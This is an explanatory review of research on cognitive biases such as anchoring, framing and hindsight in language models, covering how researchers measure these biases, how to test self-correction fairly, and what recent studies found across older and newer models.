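# Do language models correct their own cognitive biases without a repeated debiasing procedure?

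## Cognitive bias and self-correction in language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement that arises from a feature of the question that ought to make no difference to the answer. Psychologists first described such biases in people, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show some of them too. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, give a simple case. They asked models for the weight of a pelican in kilograms, with and without the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" in front of the question. They tried forty questions of this kind on eleven models, a hundred times each way, and counted a question as affected if the two sets of answers differed reliably and by more than 20 per cent on average. The share of affected questions ran from 5 per cent in a large Qwen3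 model that reasons at length before it answers to 67.5 per cent in a very small Llama model. (The count takes in shifts in either direction, so it shows that the stray number disturbed the answers, and not always that it attracted them.)

A careful person would notice that a number from a slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans and would ignore it. The practical question is whether a language model does this unaided, in a single answer, or only when someone adds a procedure, such as a warning, a second look at the answer or a cleaned-up version of the question.

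The question is still worth asking about the newest models. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models numbers described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The numbers hardly moved the estimates of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Estimates from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved by about 95 per cent of the distance between the high and the low number, on a logarithmic scale. But Jhang's preliminary screening had already shown that gpt-6.1-sol could recall too many of the true values for a proper test, and a model that can recall the true value has no bias to correct.

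### What counts as a cognitive bias

The modern study of these errors goes back to 1974, when the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people judge probabilities and quantities using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. These shortcuts are mostly useful, but they lead to errors in a predictable direction. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune being spun, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which is one reason Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute such biases to wishful thinking or lack of effort.

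*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) distinguishes social, or demographic, bias, which concerns characteristics such as race and gender, from cognitive bias, which lies in how information is processed and often depends on how the task is set up. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) gives an example of social bias. ChatGPT-4o had to assign words to the names Sara and John, and it gave Sara "home", "children" and "wedding", and John "management", "salary" and "career". This association came from training, not from a stray number or phrase in the prompt. The difference matters for self-correction because developers train models to avoid open stereotyping. A model that recognises a stereotype in its own answer may still overlook the influence of an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine.

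A wrong answer is not necessarily a biased one. If a model estimates the pelican's weight at 40 kilograms both with and without the slot machine, the estimate is far too high, but the slot machine did not cause the error. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, therefore compares two versions of a question that carry the same decision-relevant information and counts any systematic shift between them as bias, regardless of its direction or the quality of either answer. Counting shifts in both directions matters because, in all seven models that Kraishan tested, anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as it does in humans, while framing shifted them in the opposite direction. Even within one model, accuracy and resistance to bias do not always go together. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted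 an anchor when they were confidently wrong but yielded to it when their confidence was low, even if they were accurate.

The phrase "ought to make no difference" in the definition is hard to apply. Lou and Sun asked models to predict Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, told them last Sunday's was 68°F, and added a prediction from someone named Tom (60°F) or Sally (76°F). A sensible forecaster who knows nothing about Tom might still give his guess a little weight. Jhang dealt with this by presenting each number twice, once as random output and once as coming from a "reliable reference source", since only the random number's influence is clearly a fault.

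### The biases in question

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number that came up beforehand. That number can come from the person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, apparently because the students extrapolated from their first few steps.

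The framing effect is a change in choice depending on whether the same facts appear as gains or losses, such as a 60 per cent success rate or a 40 per cent failure rate. Loss aversion is a stronger wish to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs, or for a preselected option, even when switching costs nothing.

Availability bias makes things seem more common when examples come easily to mind. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with a consonant such as r than have it as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. Once people know that an event happened, hindsight bias raises the probability they say they would have given it. Bandwagon bias means adopting a majority's view in place of one's own judgement.

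To test a language model for a cognitive bias, researchers have to express the bias in text, and the text may not fully capture it. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds single sentences to multiple-choice questions in which option B is wrong. Its bandwagon sentence, "Most people think the correct answer is Option B", is close to the human case. For availability, it tells the model that B is the answer to 70 per cent of all the questions. A reader who believed this base rate would have good reason to lean towards B. For loss aversion, it threatens severe punishment for a wrong A and none for a wrong B, which also gives a rational reader a reason to choose B. Accuracy on such questions shows how well a model withstands a misleading sentence, but it is weaker evidence about the biases that Tversky and Kahneman described.

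### Six ways to get an answer

Users can try to get a less biased answer from a language model in several ways. These differ in the input the model receives and in the number of calls, or separate requests, needed to produce one final answer.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | Calls per final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single pass | The question, biasing feature included | 1 |
| Single pass with a warning | The question and an instruction about bias or care | 1 |
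| Longer reasoning | The question, with room to write out reasoning before the answer | 1 |
| One revision | The question, the model's first answer and a request to reconsider | 2 |
| Several revision rounds | The question, the earlier answers and any criticism the model has written of them | 1, plus one or two per round |
| Repeated rewriting of the question | First the question as a text to edit, then the edited question to answer | About 3 per rewrite, plus 2 |

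The first three are all single passes, in which the model is called once and gives one final answer that is not revised. The warnings vary. Lyu and colleagues test one that explicitly mentions bias, Huang and colleagues only ask the model to think "carefully and cautiously", and Kraishan has it restate every number in the question before it answers. For longer reasoning, the caller raises the limit on reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces before its final answer. Kraishan requested limits from zero to 8,192 tokens.

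A revision starts from an existing answer. Huang and colleagues give the model one extra turn to refine that answer, while Hills asks the model "could you be wrong?" once or repeatedly. When a separate call writes the criticism, each round of revision takes two calls.

In self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD), a procedure by Lyu and colleagues, the model looks for biased sentences in the question, names the bias and rewrites the question. It repeats these steps until it finds no biased sentences, then answers. The two extra calls are for the last check and the answer. A simpler method, self-help, rewrites the question once.

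When a model revises its answer, the slot machine and the first answer usually both stay in the context. The first answer may already be biased, and it gives the model another number to anchor on, much as the students anchored on their partial products. After a successful rewrite of the prompt, the call that produces the answer does not include the slot machine. The risk is instead that the rewrite misses the biasing sentence or removes something the question needed.

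In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with no outside information about whether that answer was right. Outside feedback provides such information, and it can come from a program that runs the model's code, a search result, or a person with the answer key. Even a bare "try again" is outside feedback if it comes only after wrong answers, because it reveals that the answer was wrong. Outside feedback is easy to provide for a verifiable task, such as a logic puzzle, where the answer can be compared with explicit conditions. A judgement task requires an estimate, a rating or a choice that nobody can easily check. Cognitive bias does most of its harm on judgement tasks, where the model usually has only its own reading of the question to rely on. Good results from revision with a checker are therefore weak evidence of how a model would revise a salary estimate or a risk rating.

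### Why anyone expected self-correction

Much of the expectation of self-correction comes from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (Type 1, or System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (Type 2, or System 2). Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) explain the theory to physicians in *Cognitive debiasing 1*. They argue that most biases arise in Type 1 thinking, and that only Type 2 thinking can correct a bias once it has occurred, by overriding the intuition. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man came to a busy walk-in clinic near closing time with constipation, back pain and tingling legs. The physician prescribed a stronger laxative. That night, an emergency department found that the man needed urgent surgery to relieve the nerves at the base of his spine. Croskerry and colleagues blame framing and settling on a diagnosis too early, though they concede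 that they cannot tell from a case description which kind of thinking the physician was using.

A language model's quick answer resembles Type 1 thinking and its long written deliberation resembles Type 2, so Kraishan's prediction is that bias should shrink as deliberation grows. Dual-process theory supports a weaker claim. Croskerry and colleagues note that deliberate thinking can also go wrong, as when a person carefully applies a flawed rule, and that something first has to alert the person to the need to deliberate. Longer deliberation will not remove a bias if it focuses on the wrong feature of the problem.

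The idea of asking a model to revise its answer also comes from methods that psychologists devised for people. In one of these, "consider the opposite", a person looks for reasons against their first judgement. Hills applies it to language models, arguing that their training data contain counter-evidence and descriptions of biases, which a model leaves out of its first answer but can bring up when challenged.

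Stepwise procedures owe more to medicine. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes debiasing as a series of stages: a physician is at first unaware of a bias, becomes aware of it, learns to detect it, considers changing, decides to change, begins the change and then has to maintain it. The physician also needs to know the direction and strength of the bias, and even then may still be unable to let go of the conviction. Lyu and colleagues took their sequence of recognising, analysing and addressing a bias from this clinical literature. Clinical researchers also doubt that one-shot interventions work, but their doubt concerns people, who have to change their habits permanently. Rewriting a prompt five times does not change the model, so the case for several rounds has to rest on experiments with models.

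### How well debiasing works in people

Debiasing techniques have had modest success in people. In studies collected by Croskerry and colleagues, "consider the opposite" reduced anchoring only marginally in judgements of personality, and cognitive forcing strategies, rules that require physicians to stop and consider alternatives, had minor effects. Deliberate reflection on a first diagnosis worked better, improving diagnoses in difficult cases and counteracting availability bias. The review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* also reports that reflective reasoning made first- and second-year residents more accurate. The people reflecting on diagnoses had medical training and a case they could re-examine, so they had much more to work with than someone guessing about a pelican.

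Hills describes a stronger result by Herzog and Hertwig, who had people answer factual questions, consider how they might be wrong and then answer again. Combining the two answers brought roughly ten times the improvement of a plain second guess. The benefit depended on combining them, so a procedure that keeps only the second answer may not produce the same gain.

Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the research on teaching people about bias mixed but favourable overall, though there is little of it. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that only five of 77 studies of bias in nursing tested any intervention. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 studies of teaching. Five of the 13 dealt with cognitive bias, and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial.

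Some safeguards don't depend on the physician's reasoning. Hospitals take concentrated potassium solutions off the wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. Croskerry and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for information, called exposure control, in which some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves. This is the closest human equivalent to removing the slot machine from the question, but they knew of no published examples of it.

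## How to measure a bias and test a correction

To measure a cognitive bias, a tester writes two versions of a question, a control and a treatment designed to trigger the bias, then samples several answers to each and computes the shift between them. To test a correction, such as a warning or a request to reconsider, the tester applies it to both versions and computes the shift again. This stage is the easiest to get wrong, because testers are tempted to correct only the treatment.

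### Writing the two prompts

The control prompt is the plain question. The treatment prompt is the same question plus the feature that may cause the bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generate such pairs from templates in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager sets the budget for promoting a new service by choosing one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A language model fills in the details of the scenario once, and a program copies them into both versions so that the details cannot differ by accident.

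Even this pair differs in more than the number, since the treatment prompt also contains an extra question. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to hold wording, position and format constant and vary only the cause being tested. Researchers can do this by using the same sentence in both prompts, with a high anchor in one and a low anchor in the other, or by adding a harmless sentence of similar length to the control prompt.

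A test needs many items, where an item is a separate scenario with its own control and treatment prompts. Even with a clean pair of prompts, a shift that appears with one wording may be specific to that wording. Lin recounts how GPT-4's accuracy on a puzzle about false beliefs fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it.

Two trial runs show whether the set-up works. The first is a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) performs by comparing two samples from the same model. In a bias test, this means scoring the control prompt against itself, so any measured bias is noise. The second is a positive control, a change that should move the answers. In an experiment on default options, Jhang also included in the prompt an independent adviser's recommendation, made after reviewing the person's circumstances,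 and expected a shift of at least 5 percentage points. If good advice has no effect, the model may be ignoring the added sentences, and a low bias score is then little evidence that it is unbiased.

### Sampling and scoring

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce option 5 on one call and option 7 on the next. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking a single sample per prompt mixes this noise with the prompt's effect and can make that effect look larger than it is. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version of each item, compared with Huang and colleagues' hundred.

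*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against removing noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, unless the model will actually run at that temperature. At zero, a model that otherwise picks "true" 55 per cent of the time would pick it every time. This changes the behaviour under study and can make differences between questions larger.

Kraishan turns the answers into a bias score:

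*s* = *k* × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (*n* − 1)

The two means are averages of the option numbers the model chose. There are *n* options, so the largest possible shift is *n* − 1. The factor *k* is +1 if the human bias would raise the option number and −1 if it would lower it. The score therefore runs from −1 to +1. It is positive if the model's answers shifted in the direction of the human bias, negative if they shifted the opposite way, and zero if the added feature made no difference on average. If the treatment prompt lists the options in reverse order, the tester has to convert the numbers back to the original order before averaging.

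Take an invented example on the manager's scale of eleven options. The control answers average 5.2 and the treatment answers, after the mention of 87%, average 6.8. In budget terms the model went from 42 to 58 per cent. The anchor lies above the control answer, so *k* is +1 and

*s* = (6.8 − 5.2) / (11 − 1) = 0.16.

The anchor shifted the answer by 16 per cent of the scale. If the anchor had been 12%, people would have moved down, so *k* would be −1 and the same two means would give −0.16.

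Researchers also report the magnitude of the score, |*s*|, because signed scores can cancel out. A model that scores +0.2 on one item and −0.2 on another has an average of zero, though the irrelevant feature changed its answers both times. But noise always adds to magnitudes, so a small magnitude indicates bias only if it exceeds what the null test produces. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that chose options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, but its average magnitude was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 real models. Under Kraishan's formula, random choice among eleven options would give an average magnitude of about 0.36 with one answer per version and still about 0.11 with ten.

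Different studies may also use different formulas to score a bias. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift between two answers by the larger answer, so a move from option 2 to option 4 scores 0.5 and a move from 8 to 10 scores 0.2. Kraishan's formula divides by the length of the scale and gives 0.2 for both.

### The anchoring index

The bias score needs a scale with two ends, but an estimate of a bridge's length or a city's population has no upper limit. To measure anchoring on such quantities, researchers compare the shift in the estimates with the distance between the anchors. Huang and colleagues use the older, linear version of this index, which divides the difference between the median estimates after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. Zero means the anchors had no influence, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. People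 typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, so their index cannot show whether a model's estimates moved toward the anchors or away from them.

Jhang uses logarithms and keeps the sign:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Jhang sets the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. For a bridge 90 metres long, the anchors are 135 and 60 metres. If a model answers 108 metres after the high anchor and 72 after the low one, its estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 and the anchors by a factor of 2.25, so the index is ln 1.5 / ln 2.25 = 0.5. The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, which matters when anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the linear index is 150 / 990 = 0.15,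 while the logarithmic index is ln 4 / ln 100 = 0.30. The linear index is lower because the large anchor dominates the subtraction.

The index compares two anchored answers, so it does not show whether one anchor had most of the effect. Measuring that also requires an estimate with no anchor, which Jhang collects for every item. This estimate can also reveal items for which the model already gives the true value.

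### Correcting both versions

A revision can move every treatment answer in the desired direction without reducing the bias. Suppose the model in the budget example is asked to revise its answers, and the treatment mean falls from 6.8 to 5.8. Measured against the original control mean of 5.2, the bias appears to have fallen by more than half. But the request may simply make the model more careful with money, which would lower the control answers too. If the control mean also falls by one point, to 4.2, the score is (5.8 − 4.2) / 10 = 0.16, the same as before the revision.

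| What happens | Control mean | Treatment mean | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 5.2 | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Both means fall by one point | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.16 |
| The shift disappears | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| The correction goes too far | 5.2 | 4.0 | −0.12 |
| The control answers become biased too | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |

The score needs a sign to show overcorrection. If a model's score changes from 0.16 to −0.12, the irrelevant number still affects its answer, but in the opposite direction. Without the sign, this change would look like a 25% reduction in bias.

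The score alone can be misleading, as in the last row, because a correction can bring the answers to the two versions together by spreading the bias to both. This could happen if the instruction contains the anchor, for instance "do not let the figure of 87% influence you", and the tester adds it to a control prompt that never mentioned 87%. The tester should therefore also compare the control answers before and after the correction. A change in these answers may be harmful, but the model may also have reached a better budget by thinking again. If the control prompt contained nothing to correct, though, removing the bias can't explain the change.

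A tester also cannot assume that a correction that works on one model will work on another. When Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index for irrelevant numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B. But it rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that had hardly responded to the anchors.

### When there is a right answer

On a verifiable task, the tester can also check whether revision made each answer better or worse. An answer can go from wrong to right, go from right to wrong, stay right or stay wrong. The net gain in accuracy is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions.

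The net change in accuracy can hide how many right answers a revision spoils. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, 381 went from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, but the revision spoiled 19 per cent of the answers that had been right. A net change near zero is also ambiguous. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers before and after revision because no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only four fewer correct answers after revision, but it had corrected 27 and spoiled 31.

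For this reason Zhang reports two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. (*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) makes the same split, but counts the right answers that survive.) The net gain depends on both rates and on how often the model was right to begin with:

net gain = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

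Suppose a revision corrects 40 per cent of a model's wrong answers and changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 17.5 points. A model that starts at 95 per cent loses almost 3 points, because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The gains and losses balance at an initial accuracy of about 89 per cent. A revision procedure that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one, even if it is no worse at finding the strong model's mistakes.

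*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a net gain could be luck. The test excludes questions that were right both before and after self-correction, or wrong both times. It then checks whether the rest split between improved and worsened answers more unevenly than coin tosses would. Coin tosses would be expected to produce a split like 27 to 31, but not one like 381 to 44.

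Accuracy can also mislead when the biasing sentence always recommends a wrong option, as in Lyu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. A model that learned to reject whatever option the prompt recommends would score very well on them, even though it had only reversed its bias. Adding items in which the recommended option is right would expose this, because the model would reject those options too.

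### Giving every method the same chances

Some of the early success of self-correction came from tests that compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated such tests in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1 per cent after one round of revision and was 41.8 per cent after two.

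The answer key made the first result almost inevitable. If revision stops once an answer is right, no right answer can turn wrong, so accuracy cannot fall. Each question has five options, so even a program that guessed at random among the remaining options, up to twice, would have raised accuracy from 75.8 per cent to about 88 per cent.

Even in a judgement task, which has no answer key, the tester can leak information into the correction procedure. If the tester applies the correction only to the treatment prompts, that choice reveals which questions contain a bias. Stopping once the answer returns to the control mean also leaks information, just as stopping at the right answer does in a task with an answer key. Nobody knows the control mean in real use, so the stopping rule must depend only on information available to the model.

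The instructions also have to be equally good. In another experiment that Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined, a model had to write a passage using a long list of given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, while the feedback pointed out the missing ones. Coverage rose from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent after self-correction. When the researchers put the word "ALL" into the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8 per cent, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1. For this reason, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, count a test of self-correction as fair only if it starts from the best first answer the model could have given. If the revision prompt in a bias test includes advice to disregard irrelevant numbers, the comparison should therefore include a single pass with the same advice.

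A fair test must also account for the number of calls. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, uses seven calls for three rounds. Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that comparing such a method with a single call cannot separate the value of criticism from the value of extra computation. The fair comparison is with the most common of seven independent answers. Mirzaei matched computation more closely, by counting every token the model generated, and compared seven methods with repeated sampling on mathematics problems. In 36 comparisons on small models, repeated sampling was never reliably worse than the other method, and it was reliably better in ten.

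In a bias test, all seven sampled answers come from prompts with the same anchor, so averaging them reduces the noise but doesn't change the average shift. Less noise also makes |*s*| smaller, so a procedure that averages several answers can appear to reduce bias for this reason alone. Giving the uncorrected model the same number of calls removes that advantage.

A tester should also record whether the correction ran. In Mirzaei's experiments, the Reflexion method was supposed to make the model try again whenever it judged its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct and never tried again, so its "reflection" scores were scores for a single pass.

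### Counting items, not answers

Ten answers from each of seven models to five items make 350 answers per version, but for a claim about anchoring in general, the sample size is five, the number of items. Answers to the same item share its scenario and wording, so they are not independent, even when they come from different models. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a mean, from those averages. Treating related observations as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. In one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

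Collecting more answers per item reduces the noise within each item but not the differences between items, so beyond a certain point only new items help. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong questions, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance of the final score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds from its one-answer level.

Kraishan's study has five items per bias, which is too few for this test to reach the customary 0.05 threshold. If a correction did nothing, and each item were equally likely to go up or down, all five would still move in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. So even a correction that lowered the bias on all five items would not be significant. With six items, the same probability would be 0.031, so a reduction on all six would be significant.

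A test that uses the size of the shifts does only slightly better. Suppose the five items in the budget example score 0.02, 0.08, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.34, with a mean of 0.16. With four degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.315, so the data are consistent with a negligible bias and with one that shifts answers by almost a third of the scale. Thirty items with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to roughly 0.11 to 0.21.

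A test of a correction should use the change in each item's score, before minus after, so that differences in difficulty between scenarios don't affect the result. It also needs a rule for missing answers, because a correction may produce more refusals or unreadable replies. Jhang recalculated the results for probability judgements, replacing missing values with the worst possible ones. One small effect on hindsight judgements lost its significance because of a single missing item out of ninety.

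Before the main experiment, Jhang also set the smallest effect that would matter, which was 0.10 on the anchoring index and 5 percentage points for most probability judgements. This threshold guards against treating a real but trivial reduction as a success. It also helps avoid wrongly concluding that a correction failed. A non-significant result from five items is not enough to show failure; the tester needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any reduction as large as the threshold.

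## What models do in one pass when nothing is said about bias

Most language models show measurable cognitive biases when they answer once and the prompt does not mention bias. Some of the newest large models show little of certain biases, especially the tendency to be swayed by plainly irrelevant numbers. But a model can do well on tests of one bias and badly on tests of another, and a low bias score does not show that the model noticed a bias and corrected it.

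### From GPT-3 to instruction tuning

The early tests borrowed puzzles that psychologists had written for people. One of the best known is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Readers learn that Linda was a politically active philosophy student, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, since two things can never be more probable together than either is alone. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made the same mistake.

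Hagendorff and colleagues found that GPT-3 made human-like intuitive errors, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 overcame them, according to the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). One of the tests was the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

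Training can also add biases. After a model has learned to predict text (pretraining), its developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions. Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found that this instruction tuning had introduced biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied two biases from that work, which had become more apparent after fine-tuning, together with the 30 biases of Malberg and colleagues. It traces biases to pretraining and treats fine-tuning as a later influence.

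If ChatGPT solves the bat-and-ball problem correctly in a single pass, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have learned the answer from the puzzle itself, which is widely available online. Training may have given it a better general habit, so that the wrong answer, ten cents, never became the most likely one. Or it may have started towards ten cents, checked the sum and changed course before answering. Only the third is self-correction. In the first two cases the developers did the correcting, deliberately or not, and their work may not carry over to a bias that the training missed.

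These explanations lead to different predictions. A model that has memorised a puzzle should do worse on a new one with the same structure, and a model that corrects itself while reasoning should do worse when it has to answer without reasoning first. Familiar wording can also make errors more likely. Jhang's review mentions an experiment in which models committed the conjunction fallacy less often when meaningless strings replaced the trigger words in a Linda-style problem. Results on newly written questions therefore deserve more weight than results on the classic ones.

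### Thirty biases and forty-five models

Malberg and colleagues ran the widest test. They chose 30 of the 188 known biases on a chart, mostly the ones that come up most often in management research. For each bias, GPT-4o adapted one pair of control and treatment prompts to 200 managerial decisions, five times each, which produced 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three. Twenty models then chose an answer to both versions of every test. They could reason freely before choosing, and a second prompt only extracted the chosen option, so this was still a single pass.

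Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. On their scale, the average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring, and 0.33 each for loss aversion, hindsight bias and the bandwagon effect. Scores varied widely between models, and on the bandwagon effect they ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers saw no clear relation between bias and either model size or general ability. For example, the more capable GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.35.

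In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested more models on fewer biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. A program filled in each template 25 ways, and the researchers presented every resulting scenario at five levels of detail. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent in OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model.

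The study has no control prompts, so those percentages are not bias scores in the sense used so far. Knipper and colleagues count how often a model picks the option they consider biased, so the count includes ordinary mistakes and depends on their judgement of each option. Some of those judgements are open to dispute. In one illustration, the choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but a person who takes the sure 100 may simply dislike risk. Another asks which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician, when one wears overalls and boots and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues consider it biased to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, although overalls are real evidence about someone's trade. Questions of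 this kind, which test for representativeness bias, gave some of the worst results in the study, with 49 to 60 per cent of answers counted as biased, depending on the level of detail.

Prompts at the third and fourth levels of detail often also asked for rationality, with instructions to be "objective", "accurate" or "fair". The least detailed prompts come closest to not mentioning bias, and with them 39 per cent of answers were biased on average, compared with 34.5 per cent for the most detailed ones. More detail did not reduce every bias. The share of biased answers fell from 28 per cent at the first level to 13 per cent at the fourth for availability bias, but for overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that the situation may explain) it rose from 33 per cent at the first level to 48 per cent at the third.

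Unlike Malberg and colleagues, Knipper and colleagues found that larger models did better, at least up to about 32 billion parameters. The two results are probably compatible. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so it picks fewer wrong options, but it may still shift its answer as far as a smaller model does when an irrelevant number appears.

The same data show training removing one bias and strengthening another. Qwen2.5-14B gave biased answers to 64 per cent of the framing questions. A Qwen model of the same size, retrained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, did so on only 17 per cent. On overattribution, however, the share rose from 37 to 57 per cent. (The retrained model also reasons at greater length before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning.)

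Two answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, show why an explanation is poor evidence of self-correction. After mentioning a recent plane crash, the researchers asked whether to take a flight. The model chose yes and explained that anecdotes do not represent the statistics. They also asked who was more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who was formally dressed. The model could have answered "either", but it picked Benjamin, then added that there is no definitive link between clothing and profession. In both cases it gave its choice before its explanation. A language model writes its text in order, so neither explanation could have affected the choice.

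### The newest models

Jhang's November 2026 study tests much more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Its five experiments cover anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction fallacy and the status quo. Many of the items are new, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen them.

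The table shows average results when the models gave a single estimate. Zero means no shift, except for the conjunction fallacy, where probability theory predicts a negative number.

| Model | Anchoring index, random number | Conjunction fallacy (points) | Hindsight shift (points) | Effect of a status quo label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −1.4 | 46.0 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
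| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.1 | 9.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −1.1 | −3.1 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 9.6 | 49.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 13.0 | 46.4 | −1.6 |

Sonnet 5.5 provides the best evidence of resistance to anchoring. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its index runs from −0.07 to just under 0.10, and Jhang considered 0.10 the smallest important effect. When the same numbers came from a "reliable reference source", its index was 0.49, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol was 0.43. Both models therefore used numbers from a source described as reliable rather than ignoring every number in the prompt, which is roughly what a careful person would do.

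The open models' figures are far less certain. The interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from −0.94 to 0.98, so its low average does not show that it resists bias. Even Qwen3-8B's striking index of 0.95 has an interval from −0.23 to 2.23. A few items with extreme answers can dominate these averages.

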